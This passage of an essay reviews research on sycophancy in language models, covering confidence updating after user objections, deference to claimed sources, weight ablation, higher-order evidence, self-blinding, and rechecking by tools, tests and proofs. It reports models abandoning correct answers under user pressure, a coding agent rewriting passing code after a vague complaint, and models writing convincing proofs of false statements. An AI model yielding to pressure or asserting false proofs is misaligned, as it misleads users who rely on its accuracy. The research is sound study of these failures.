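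But the model also gave opposing advice too much weight. Since the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule determined how far the model's confidence should move. When the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule allows, and supporting advice 1.1 times as far. When the answer was visible, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing it and found that opposing advice still moved the model's confidence twice as far as it should have.

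An adviser who is right only half the time should not change an assistant's confidence. Yet when Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, it usually switched to such an adviser's choice if its confidence was below 0.77. It should have followed an adviser with 60% accuracy only when its confidence was below 0.6, but it usually did so whenever its confidence was below 0.92. Such an assistant would probably drop an answer it held with 0.8 confidence if the 60% adviser objected, though the objection should only lower its confidence to 0.73.

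The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the figure Bayes' rule gives.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Not revealed | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Same answer | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposite answer | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The last column is closer to what happens when a user objects, because in an ordinary conversation the assistant can see its earlier answer. In that column the two errors nearly cancelled out, and Gemma was slightly too confident after opposing advice.

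Suppose a model is 0.7 confident in its answer, and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall by 0.09, to 0.61. If showing the model its own answer raises its confidence by 0.21, and the objection then lowers it by twice as much as it should, the model ends at 0.73, which looks stubborn. If the adviser is 80% accurate, confidence should fall by 0.33, to 0.37. With the same two errors, it would end at 0.25, which looks too yielding. The averages won't apply exactly to every question, but they show how the same model can change its confidence too little after a weak objection and too much after a strong one.

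Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, o1-preview and a small DeepSeek model. GPT-4o made both errors. o1-preview favoured answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't access the probabilities needed to test its updating. The DeepSeek model couldn't follow the advice at all. The ratios of 2.58 and 1.1 shouldn't be used to correct a current assistant, because these models are now old and users don't come with a stated accuracy.

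### When the user keeps objecting

*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in longer medical conversations. The models diagnosed 897 patients from case reports and answered 1,000 questions about research abstracts with "yes", "no" or "maybe". After each answer, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote four increasingly insistent messages. The first expressed mild confusion, the second restated the disagreement, the third offered a personal anecdote and the fourth was openly sceptical. o4-mini also judged whether the model had changed its answer.

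The table gives the percentage of first answers that four of the models still maintained after the first and last messages.

| Model | Diagnoses, after first message | Diagnoses, after fourth | Abstracts, after first message | Abstracts, after fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97 | 81 | 90 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 83 | 62 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 39 | 45 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 16 | 53 | 16 |

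Sonnet 4.5 abandoned more than half of its diagnoses after the first message, which is the closest to a bare objection. The later messages combine pressure with weak evidence, such as an anecdote about a relative.

Most models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. On the abstracts, GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that user pressure overrides whatever signs of correctness the models have. But they also noticed that models tended to choose "maybe", which is hard to argue against, and keep it. If many of the wrong first answers were "maybe", that tendency may explain why wrong answers survived more often.

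The exact percentages also depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 500 of the diagnoses, it found fewer reversals in every model, though Google's models still reversed least often and Anthropic's most often. The Claude models also ran without extended thinking and with a limit of 300 tokens per reply. These settings could matter a good deal, since Lee's Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers when allowed a long reply but only 12% when limited to 96 tokens.

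Very small models seem to gain little from being challenged. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 42% of trivia conversations, but corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. This comparison makes the models look a little worse than they are, because a trivia question has many wrong answers and usually only one right one.

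Some of the same models look much firmer on a different test. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli (2025) added a false claim from a self-described expert to the end of a multiple-choice question. GPT-5 adopted the expert's answer 4% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 at most 11%, compared with 80% for the older GPT-4. Yet in the medical conversations, GPT-5 abandoned 38% of its answers about abstracts in response to mild confusion. *PARROT* counts only moves to the answer the expert named, and the expert speaks before the model has answered. A low score on this kind of test therefore doesn't show that a model will withstand a plain "No, that's wrong" later in a conversation.

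### Does it matter who makes the claim?

Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by changing the source of a claim while keeping the claim the same. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a tempting wrong option. The sentence either gave the option as the user's own belief ("I believe the answer is") or cited someone the user had asked, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources.

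Models moved toward the wrong option whichever source endorsed it. An unsupported claim from the user had more effect than one from a friend or stranger, but much less than one from an expert or reference work. Models also followed a source more often when they were told in the prompt that it was right 90% of the time than when they were told 50% or 20%. When the user endorsed one wrong option and a professor endorsed another, the models that changed their answers mostly switched to the professor's.

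*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found a similar preference in four models that received conflicting advice from a person and another language model. When the models changed their answers, they moved toward the person's advice 81% to 95% of the time if the person was an expert, but only 28% to 40% if the person was a friend.

An assistant should give more weight to better sources, but a prompt can make a source sound better than it is. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, a user's claim that a lookup tool had returned an answer moved most models nearly as much as a real result from the tool. A user who wants an assistant to abandon the answer 1874 could be much more likely to succeed by inventing a search result than by saying "No".

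Models can also change their answers when nobody is disagreeing with them. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, showed seven models an anonymous argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23% of its right answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97%. Every model switched more often when told it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma had more confidence in a visible answer when that answer was its own.

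### Too much weight on weak claims, or a desire for approval?

If models agreed with users to win their approval, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues found almost no such difference, as the first section described. This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions. To check, the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer and added a points game in which the best move depended on whether the user would see it.

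This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their factual answers to please whoever was watching. Approval may still have shaped their behavior, because a model rewarded often enough for agreeing during training could have acquired a habit of agreeing that continues when no user is present.

Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a simple desire to please doesn't explain Gemma's behavior. They say sycophancy usually means giving too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, but Gemma gave too much weight only to disagreement. I don't find this very convincing, because a model could please someone who already agreed with it without changing anything. It seems more telling that the adviser was another language model, which Gemma had no obvious reason to please.

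Some findings point to an effect specific to users. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, unsupported claims had more influence when they came from the user than from a neutral third party. This might reflect approval-seeking, or an assumption that users know more about their own questions than a third party does. The clearest evidence of conformity for its own sake is still the experiment by Bito and colleagues, in which models voted differently on a named ballot, though the vote was only about which fruit to display.

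When assistants yield on factual questions, it is probably mostly because they give weak claims too much weight. They also seem to give a claim extra weight when it comes from a user, but this effect is smaller than the difference in weight between an unsupported opinion and a textbook.

### What happens when researchers remove the tendency

If yielding to users and learning from good sources depend on the same parts of a model, weakening one should weaken the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given way to a user, who proposed a wrong answer in half of the cases and only doubted the right one in the other half. They then estimated which of the model's billions of weights (the numbers it learns in training) contributed most to giving way. From these they excluded the weights that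 mattered for ordinary answers, and they set 1,000 of the remaining ones to zero.

The altered Llama gave way to a user's follow-up challenge 49% of the time on one set of questions, down from 85%. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed. But it became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, even though the researchers had used no such cases to choose the weights. When a reliable source supplied the right answer to a question Llama had got wrong, the model shifted toward that answer less than half as much as before, measured in log-odds.

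The researchers then chose weights again, using only cases in which the model had followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two tendencies share many weights but not all. It may be possible to reduce one tendency without the other.

In the same experiment, when the user wrote that they didn't think the answer was correct and named no other, the unaltered Llama's odds on its answer fell by a factor of about 28 if the answer was right and about 5 if it was wrong. The objections of Huang's real users justified dividing the odds by only 1.2 to 1.7. Dividing by 28 would lower an answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.13. These odds come from raw letter probabilities, which can change much more than a model's accuracy does, so the factor of 28 probably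 overstates the effect. Even so, it is hard to see why an objection should lower the odds more when the answer is right.

### The trade-off between resisting and learning

As the first section noted, Opus 5 accepted far fewer of users' suggestions than Sonnet 5 did, but it also followed sources that the prompt described as trustworthy much less often (27% against 98%). These rates don't show which model did better, because half of the suggestions would have corrected a wrong answer and half would have replaced a right one. A model that accepted every suggestion would be right half the time, as would a model that accepted none. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything from trustworthy sources, so its accuracy there must have been between 48% and 52%. Opus 5's could have been anywhere from 23% to 77%, depending on how many of the suggestions it accepted were correct.

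A textbook that is wrong half the time isn't trustworthy, but the models had no way to know that these sources were wrong that often. Given the evidence available at the time, Sonnet 5 was right to follow the sources but followed users too readily. Opus 5 responded better to users but was too slow to follow the sources.

Simple instructions don't remove the trade-off. Shapira and colleagues used system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to warn models against deferring to users, without mentioning other sources. The models then accepted fewer suggestions from both users and other sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

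All of these tests required the model to reply with a single letter. When Lee's models could reason before answering, their tendencies to abandon right answers and to correct wrong ones varied separately, both in behaviour and in internal activity. The trade-off may therefore be weaker in an assistant that can think before it replies. This needs testing, since Lee's models were small and were tested with only one kind of challenge.

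### How far the newest models move

Most of these studies count changed answers, but an assistant can also shift toward a user by sounding less sure. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured such shifts in 18 models, using 349 claims. One was that daily social media use raises adolescents' anxiety and depression by more than a certain amount. For each claim, they generated messages from users who sounded anywhere from sceptical to convinced, and had other models estimate how much confidence each message and each reply expressed. A score of 20 means that the confidence expressed in the replies, measured in log-odds, moved on average a fifth as far as the users' did.

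Among the leading models in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 in conversation and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28. Suppose a user makes it clear that they give 1874 only a 10% chance of being right. A model with a score of 28 would divide its odds by about 1.85, lowering its expressed confidence from 0.8 with a neutral user to 0.68 with this one. That reduction is only slightly larger than the objections of Huang's users justified.

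Botas and colleagues chose questions on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, so the models gave objections too much weight in this test. A score of 0 is about right for such questions, but it would be too low for a question about when a local bridge was built, where the user might know more than the model. Because the test leaves out questions of that second kind, it can't distinguish a model that recognises when users have nothing to add from one that ignores every objection.

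Every model's score rose when users gave it a task that assumed the claim was true, even though the researchers kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. Fable 5's score rose to 19, and the highest score among the leading models was 70. An assistant that stands by 1874 when a user disputes it might still write "Opened 1876" if the same user asked it to draft a plaque.

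## What should an assistant make of its own trained bias toward agreement?

An assistant may have good reason to think that its training has made it too ready to agree with users. Its developers may have told it so, or its training text may have included the research. This evidence affects how far the assistant can trust its own judgement when a user says that 1874 is wrong. It has no bearing on when the bridge opened, so a railway historian who heard about it would have no reason to rethink the date. Philosophers have studied this kind of higher-order evidence mainly through people who learn that something has impaired their reasoning, like the pilot short of oxygen.

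### Mushrooms, drugs and optimistic forecasts

In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz describe an anaesthetist called Anton who must choose between two doses, A and B. He studies the medical evidence and correctly concludes that B is right. Then the hospital's chef confesses that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors in this state choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were in fact harmless, but neither man knows this. Sliwa and Horowitz think Anton's confidence in B should fall to 0.6.

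Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes someone who solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles almost invariably wrong while feeling perfectly clear-headed, so feeling sure of the answer is little reassurance. An assistant that yields too easily may likewise find a user's objection just as convincing when it is mistaken as when it is valid.

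The mushrooms make Anton less reliable without pushing him toward either dose, whereas a bias toward agreement pushes the assistant toward the user's view. The assistant's bias is more like that of a forecaster in another of Christensen's examples, who learns that their predictions have been systematically too optimistic. The forecaster should become less confident when predicting sunshine, but this bias is no reason to doubt a prediction of rain. In a similar case from *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, a detective is disposed to think the butler innocent because they are friends. If the detective concludes that the butler is guilty anyway, the friendship is no reason to doubt that conclusion.

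### Matching confidence to reliability

Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015) discusses calibrationism, the view that your credence should equal the probability that your judgement is correct, worked out without relying on the reasoning in question. This view extends Elga's test for disagreements to any evidence that you may have made a mistake. It also includes a form of Independence, so the pilot can't dismiss the warning about oxygen by pointing out that the gauges show enough fuel.

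Calibrationists disagree about which claim should receive this credence. Suppose pilots who are short of oxygen are right 60% of the time. One such pilot misreads the gauges, which show too little fuel, and judges that there is enough. On one version of the view, the pilot should be 0.6 confident that there is enough fuel, because that was the pilot's judgement, while on the other, the pilot should be 0.6 confident that there isn't, because that is what the gauges support.

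Schoenfield objects that the first version makes it too easy to count as rational, since almost anyone whose confidence matched their expected reliability would qualify, however badly they had read the gauges. Sliwa and Horowitz defend the second version for a similar reason. Anton's colleague Anna studies the same evidence, wrongly chooses dose A and hears the same confession. If each only had to be 0.6 confident in their own conclusion, Anna would be as rational as Anton. Schoenfield also rejects the second version, because she thinks it lacks a good motivation.

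The second version has the same practical problem for an assistant as the right reasons view. Developers who know the right answer can use the second version to grade the assistant, but the assistant can only follow the first.

### Can a belief be rational if you have reason to doubt it?

Some philosophers reject calibrationism altogether. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that calibrationism makes correct rules conflict. If the gauges guarantee that there is enough fuel, one rule requires the pilot to believe that there is, and another requires the pilot to suspend judgement because of the altitude.

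We could add an exception to the first rule for people who have reason to doubt their reasoning. But the pilot might also have reason to doubt whether they had applied the exception correctly, and would then need another exception. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the series of exceptions has to stop at some rule that evidence of error can't override. If we accept such a rule, it is unclear why it couldn't be the original rule about the gauges. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when you have strong evidence that it isn't.

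In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009), Weatherson argues against the assumption, which he finds behind views like calibrationism, that your judgement replaces the evidence you based it on. Facts about a teenager's driving can replace her age as evidence, as in Kelly's insurance example, but Weatherson denies that judgements replace evidence in this way. The person who solved the logic puzzle still has the premises, which still entail the answer. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), he argues more generally that what matters is following the correct principles, whatever your own principles are.

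Sliwa and Horowitz argue against the view that Anton should stay highly confident in B while doubting that his evidence supports it. Their argument resembles Elga's about the horse races. If Anton reasoned this way about many patients, he could conclude from his apparent success that the mushrooms hadn't affected him, even though he hadn't checked any of the doses.

A sycophantic assistant's record of how often its users are right could be worthless, because the assistant is biased toward agreeing with them. If it looked back at 100 objections to dates it had given and found that it had judged 90 of them valid, it might conclude that users are nearly always right, but it would need to look up the dates to know whether they were.

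This dispute matters less to developers than to philosophers. According to the encyclopedia, Lasonen-Aarnio now thinks that a pilot who ignores the warning may be believing what the evidence supports, but is also showing a disposition that will usually turn out badly. Schoenfield distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you need to leave at 10:30 and are always late, you should plan to leave at 10. Bradley (2025) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism* that the competing answers are true in different contexts. Developers choose dispositions and plans for an assistant that will carry them out imperfectly, so they have reason to make it allow for its bias even if Lasonen-Aarnio is right about the pilot.

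### How good is the evidence of bias?

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that human raters, and the preference models trained to predict their choices, sometimes favoured agreeable answers over true ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's 2026 proof, described in the first section, shows how training on such ratings can strengthen an assistant's bias toward agreement.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take the user's side because it is the user's. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over how soon to wash the dishes. They gave the model both parties' full accounts and asked which side it would take. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one the user called "my side".

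A model that judged a dispute only on its merits would favour the same party whichever one was the user. Qwen2.5-7B leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 did so on average, but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. Changing which party was the user moved the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of siding with a given party by an average of 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. These shifts are very large, but they come from the raw probabilities of one-word answers, which can be extreme.

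This is good evidence of a bias toward the user in these two models. But both models are old, and most of the disputes were about fairness rather than facts. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, hardly moved toward users' positions in conversation when Botas and colleagues tested it. The history of preference training is a reason to test an assistant for bias, but it can't show how biased the assistant is.

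### What a biased assistant should discount

Suppose the assistant is 0.8 confident in 1874 and a user's objection has a likelihood ratio of 2, so its confidence falls to 0.67. It then reconsiders the question and gets the impression either that the user has a point or that its answer stands.

An unbiased assistant might get the impression that the user has a point after 70% of valid objections and 10% of mistaken ones. This impression has a likelihood ratio of 7, so it should lower the assistant's confidence further, to 0.22. Now suppose a trained bias produces the same impression in half of the cases where the assistant would otherwise have stood by its answer. The assistant then gets the impression after 85% of valid objections and 55% of mistaken ones. The ratio is about 1.5, so the assistant's confidence should fall only to 0.56.

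The bias doesn't weaken the evidence an assistant gets from concluding that its answer stands. The biased assistant reaches this conclusion after 15% of valid objections and 45% of mistaken ones, compared with 30% and 90% for the unbiased assistant. Both are three times as likely to reach it when the answer is right.

| Assistant | Confidence if it thinks the user has a point | Confidence if it thinks its answer stands |
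|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Biased toward agreement | 0.56 | 0.86 |

If the bias were so strong that every objection seemed convincing, finding an objection convincing would be no evidence that it was right, and the assistant should stay at 0.67. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains this by treating a person's reasoning as an instrument. If an instrument is right only half the time, its reading should not change your confidence. If you were 0.8 confident that a wall was red before you saw it, and you later learn that your colour vision is no better than chance, you should return to 0.8, not 0.5.

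The assistant should go back to 0.67, not 0.8, because the user's objection is still evidence. It shouldn't reason "I agree too easily, so this user is probably mistaken," because its own bias isn't evidence about the bridge.

The bias can also be a reason to yield more, because it may already have shaped the answer the user objects to. Users often reveal what they think before the assistant answers, and Shapira and colleagues note that framing or tone alone can reveal it. Suppose 1,000 users ask questions like "It opened before 1880, didn't it?" and 60% of their suggestions are right. An unbiased assistant that is right 80% of the time, independently of the users, would agree with 480 right suggestions and 80 wrong ones, so 86% of its agreeing answers would be right. If a bias makes it agree in half the cases where it would have disagreed, it agrees with 540 right suggestions and 240 wrong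 ones, and only 69% of its agreeing answers are right. When it contradicts the user despite the bias, it is right 73% of the time.

If a user the biased assistant agreed with later writes, "No, that's wrong," and this objection is four times as likely if the assistant is wrong as if it is right, the assistant's confidence should fall to 0.36, compared with 0.60 for an unbiased assistant.

### When the size of the bias is unknown

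An assistant usually doesn't have the figures these corrections require. The bias varies widely between models, as the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 suggests, and GPT-4.1's results show that the direction of the bias can vary between questions. If an unbiased assistant assumes it has the bias in the table, its confidence will stay at 0.56 when it should fall to 0.22, and it will keep defending answers that are probably wrong. If it thinks it is equally likely to have that bias or none, its confidence should be 0.46.

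The encyclopedia describes a general form of this problem, raised by Horowitz and Schoenfield. Someone who reasons perfectly becomes less accurate by responding to evidence that their reasoning is flawed. An assistant whose developers have already removed its bias could likewise lose accuracy by assuming that what it has read about other models applies to itself. Developers can help by giving the assistant measurements of bias in its own version.

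Training against sycophancy may also have gone too far in some models, making them slow to accept good corrections as well as bad ones. Instructions can overcorrect too. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user, by 5.9 in log-odds. Telling it to ignore which party was the user, or to estimate its answer if it didn't know, reduced the bias toward the user but didn't remove it.

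The judgement that corrects for the bias may be biased too. Weatherson quotes a case from Andy Egan and Adam Elga about a navigator who tends to take the wrong road, even when he goes against his first inclination. Egan and Elga say he should suspend judgement and let someone else navigate if possible. An assistant could have the same trouble if a user wrote, "You're only standing your ground because they trained you not to be sycophantic." The bias that makes it too ready to accept objections about the bridge could make it too ready to accept this one.

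### Do models know their own tendencies?

Models can describe some of the ways training has shaped them. In research that Christian and Mazor review, models could report arbitrary preferences that researchers had trained into them. After further training to predict their own behaviour, models could also estimate how they would respond to hypothetical questions.

Christian and Mazor's own experiments suggest that models are much worse at judging how a particular piece of information affected them. They gave models 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They then asked the models to estimate what they would have decided without those details, and could check the estimates against the models' actual decisions.

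The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from those decisions, in log-odds.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Estimate your answer if you didn't know them | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Consider only a version with them removed | 3.8 | 7.3 |

Every instruction moved the models further from what they had actually decided without the details, even when the conversation included a version of the case with race and gender removed and the model was told to consider only that version. The instructions did reduce some of the differences in how the models treated different groups, but the models estimated their own decisions poorly. People have similar trouble, and often can't reconstruct what they would have thought before they learned something.

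An assistant might therefore know that it tends to agree with users and still be unable to tell whether that tendency is why it now doubts 1874. Asking it to imagine that nobody had objected is unlikely to help much.

### Asking a copy that hasn't seen the objection

People can't forget what they know to judge a question afresh, but a model can send the question to a new copy of itself that never had the information. Christian and Mazor call this *self-blinding*. For disputes between a user and someone else, they gave each model the verdict of a copy that had seen both accounts under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", so the copy couldn't tell which party was the user.

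GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict in 79% of cases. Both models still favoured the user on average, but much less than with instructions alone.

GPT-4.1 followed the copy more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But a simpler explanation could be that a model already leaning toward the user more readily accepts a second opinion that points the same way, whether or not it recognises that leaning as a bias.

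The researchers wrote the prompts for these copies themselves, because the models rarely consulted a copy to overcome sycophancy and often left out necessary information when they did. Developers could automate this step, but it would require extra computation and slow the reply.

Self-blinding needs a change for the bridge, because the user's objection is evidence about the date. The copy doesn't need to know which party is the user, since being the user is no evidence of being right. The assistant should ask the copy about the bridge without mentioning the objection, then lower the copy's confidence by as much as the objection warrants. If the copy is 0.8 confident in 1874 and the objection has a likelihood ratio of 2 against that date, the assistant should end at 0.67, however persuasive it found the user. The assistant could instead start from a confidence figure it recorded before the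 objection.

If the copy is confident in 1874 but the assistant now doubts it, the doubt probably came from the conversation. If the copy doubts 1874 too, the assistant has a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on its readiness to agree. The copy's confidence doesn't confirm the date, though, because the copy learned from the same text as the assistant and will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

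## When should the assistant recheck its answer instead of weighing opinions?

When Christensen calculates that each person's share of the restaurant bill is $43 and his friend gets $45, they should do the sum again, preferably with a calculator. The equal weight view is about how confident they should be in each figure until then. Likewise, if an assistant can open an archive page about the bridge, the weight it gives the user's opinion may matter only until it reads the page.

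### The case for double-checking

*Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* makes checking central to how we should respond to doubts about our reasoning. In its main example, Andrea has worked out that a bill comes to $45 but has evidence that she may have made a mistake. She then has a duty to check the sum, which conflicts with simply keeping her belief. The conflict is milder for an assistant with degrees of confidence, because it can lower its confidence in a date from 0.8 to 0.67 and also look the date up.

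Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, argues, against some philosophers, that it can be reasonable to investigate a question when you already know the answer, because you may have good reason to set aside some of what you know. A surgeon who knows which kidney to remove can sensibly look at the patient's file once more before operating. Setting the answer aside also improves the check. An assistant that searches for "bridge opened 1874" will tend to find pages that give that date, so it should search for the bridge's opening date instead.

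But checking has to stop somewhere. Friedman's *Checking Again* (2019) describes someone who turns off the stove, looks at the dial before leaving the house, looks again a moment later, and then wonders whether the dial is broken. Another look at the dial can correct a careless first look, but finding out whether the dial is broken requires a different check, such as holding a hand over the burner. Similarly, if a user keeps objecting after the assistant has read an archive page, rereading it will achieve little, but a second source might help.

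### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth making if its expected gain is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the assistant's confidence after the objection, *d* the share of wrong answers that the check would correct, *V* the value of correcting a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of checking. If the check almost never leads the assistant to abandon a right answer, it should check when

(1 − *p*)*dV* > *C*.

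Suppose a search would correct 90% of wrong dates. At 0.8 confidence, the expected gain from searching is 0.18*V*. An objection with a likelihood ratio of 2 lowers confidence to 0.67 and raises the expected gain to 0.30*V*. The objection is too weak to make the assistant drop 1874, but it could make a search worthwhile. For 2 + 2 = 4, the expected gain stays close to zero even after the user objects.

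How the assistant weighed the objection also matters much less after a good check. Suppose an archive page has a 98% chance of giving 1874 if that is the right year and a 2% chance if it isn't. The table compares three assistants that were each 0.8 confident before the user objected.

| Confidence after the objection | If the page gives 1874 | If the page gives another year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (ignored the user) | 0.995 | 0.08 |
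| 0.50 (gave equal weight) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.33 (followed a strong objection) | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The three assistants disagreed about whether 1874 was probably right, and now they nearly agree. These figures apply only if the assistant's 0.8 doesn't already reflect what is on the page.

### Going over one's own reasoning

An assistant with no tools can still reread its reasoning and revise its answer, which researchers call *intrinsic self-correction*. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer without outside feedback, and gave a revised one.

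The table shows Claude Haiku 4.5's results on three kinds of question, as percentages of all questions. In the first kind, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

| Questions | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 75.6 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 93.6 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 34.5 |
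| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 |

On the formulas, review removed about two thirds of the errors, averaged across the five models. Finding values that satisfy a formula is hard, but a proposed solution can be tested by substituting it in, so the second pass can use a different and much easier method than the first. On the reasoning questions, Haiku lost more than a third of its right answers, and its overall score did not improve. On the exam, it lost over three quarters of its right answers, and its score rose slightly only because it had so many wrong answers to replace.

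Most of the models gained from review on most tasks. Stav and colleagues had other models rate how easy it was to verify answers to each type of reasoning question. Gains were larger where answers were easier to verify, and small or negative on tasks such as recommending films. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that models improved both with and without outside resources, but more steadily with them.

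An assistant that remembers a bridge opening in 1874 can't check the date by substituting it into a formula, just as it can't check a film recommendation that way. If it thinks again and still remembers 1874, it has gained little evidence that the date is right.

Rereading can be more useful if the assistant focuses on the weakest part of its answer. In one of Bui's experiments, models drafted an answer, listed the claims it depended on, and rechecked the one they were least sure of. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose by 1 to 5 percentage points in all four models tested. The models' stated confidence also became more accurate, though the prompt helped by telling them to multiply their confidence in the separate claims and to cap the result at 80% if any claim was doubtful. But on short command-line tasks, the strongest model completed 33% with the extra checks and 45% without them, a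 difference that could be due to chance.

### Arithmetic

A calculator is a good check on mental arithmetic because it doesn't make the same kinds of mistake. In Christensen's careful-checking case, once he has worked out $43 several ways and got the same answer each time, an ordinary slip no longer plausibly explains why his friend says $45. An assistant can therefore give a user's "No" less weight after using a calculator than before.

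A calculator can't catch a mistake in the numbers the user provides. Suppose a user asks an assistant to split a $215 bill among six people with a 20% tip. The assistant says $43 each, the user says that's wrong, and a calculator confirms $43. If the user forgot to mention a $10 dessert, each person actually owes $45, so the user is right to object even though the assistant's arithmetic is correct. The assistant should therefore ask whether $215 was the full bill before insisting on its answer.

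### Code

Tests play a similar role for code, and they can also prevent unnecessary changes. In one of Bui's examples, a coding agent built a feature to keep a user's cookies while they logged in to a website. The code passed all 153 tests, which were hidden from the agent. A simulated user then wrote that the cookie handling "doesn't seem right" and asked the agent to redo it. The agent apologised and rewrote the code, which then failed three of the tests.

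Passing tests shows only that the code works in the cases the tests cover. In another of Bui's experiments, agents finished and tested their code before anyone reviewed it. Depending on the model, between 2% and 28% of these first versions passed all the hidden tests. An agent whose own tests pass should therefore be fairly confident about the behaviour those tests cover, but much less confident that the whole program is right.

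A user who objects to tested code without giving a reason may have seen it fail in a case the tests don't cover, and rerunning those tests won't reveal the failure. Bui instructed agents to rerun the relevant tests after each complaint and leave the code alone if the tests passed. Across four models, these agents fixed 38% of the faults that users correctly reported, compared with 56% for ordinary agents. An assistant would do better to ask the user which input fails and turn that input into a new test.

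### Proofs

Rereading is a particularly unreliable check on a proof, because a model can write a convincing argument for something false. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make them false, and an expert reviewed each one. One problem originally asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered version asked for a proof that all its roots are real.

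GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it still offered a proof of the false statement 29% of the time, compared with 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 "proved" the false version in 21.5% of cases where it could solve the original and 47.7% where it couldn't. A model's review of its own answer is therefore least useful on problems it can't solve, which are the ones where its answer most needs checking.

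Petrov and colleagues tried several ways to reduce false proofs. Having a small Qwen model repeatedly verify and refine its own proofs reduced its rate of false proofs from 55.6% to 43.1%. When models chose the best of their own four attempts, they often picked a false proof over one that identified the problem. Telling models to check the statement before trying to prove it helped DeepSeek-V3.1 most, cutting its rate by 34 percentage points.

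These models are more than a year old, but greater mathematical ability hasn't removed the problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, but that models still frequently claimed to prove false statements.

Errors can also spread from one proof to others that depend on it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted an unreleased model's work on 372 mathematical problems in October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Anyone who had treated the agreement among the three as confirmation would have counted the same mistake three times. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of which needed repairs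 to their proofs. The three withdrawals were a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but they came within a day, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge.

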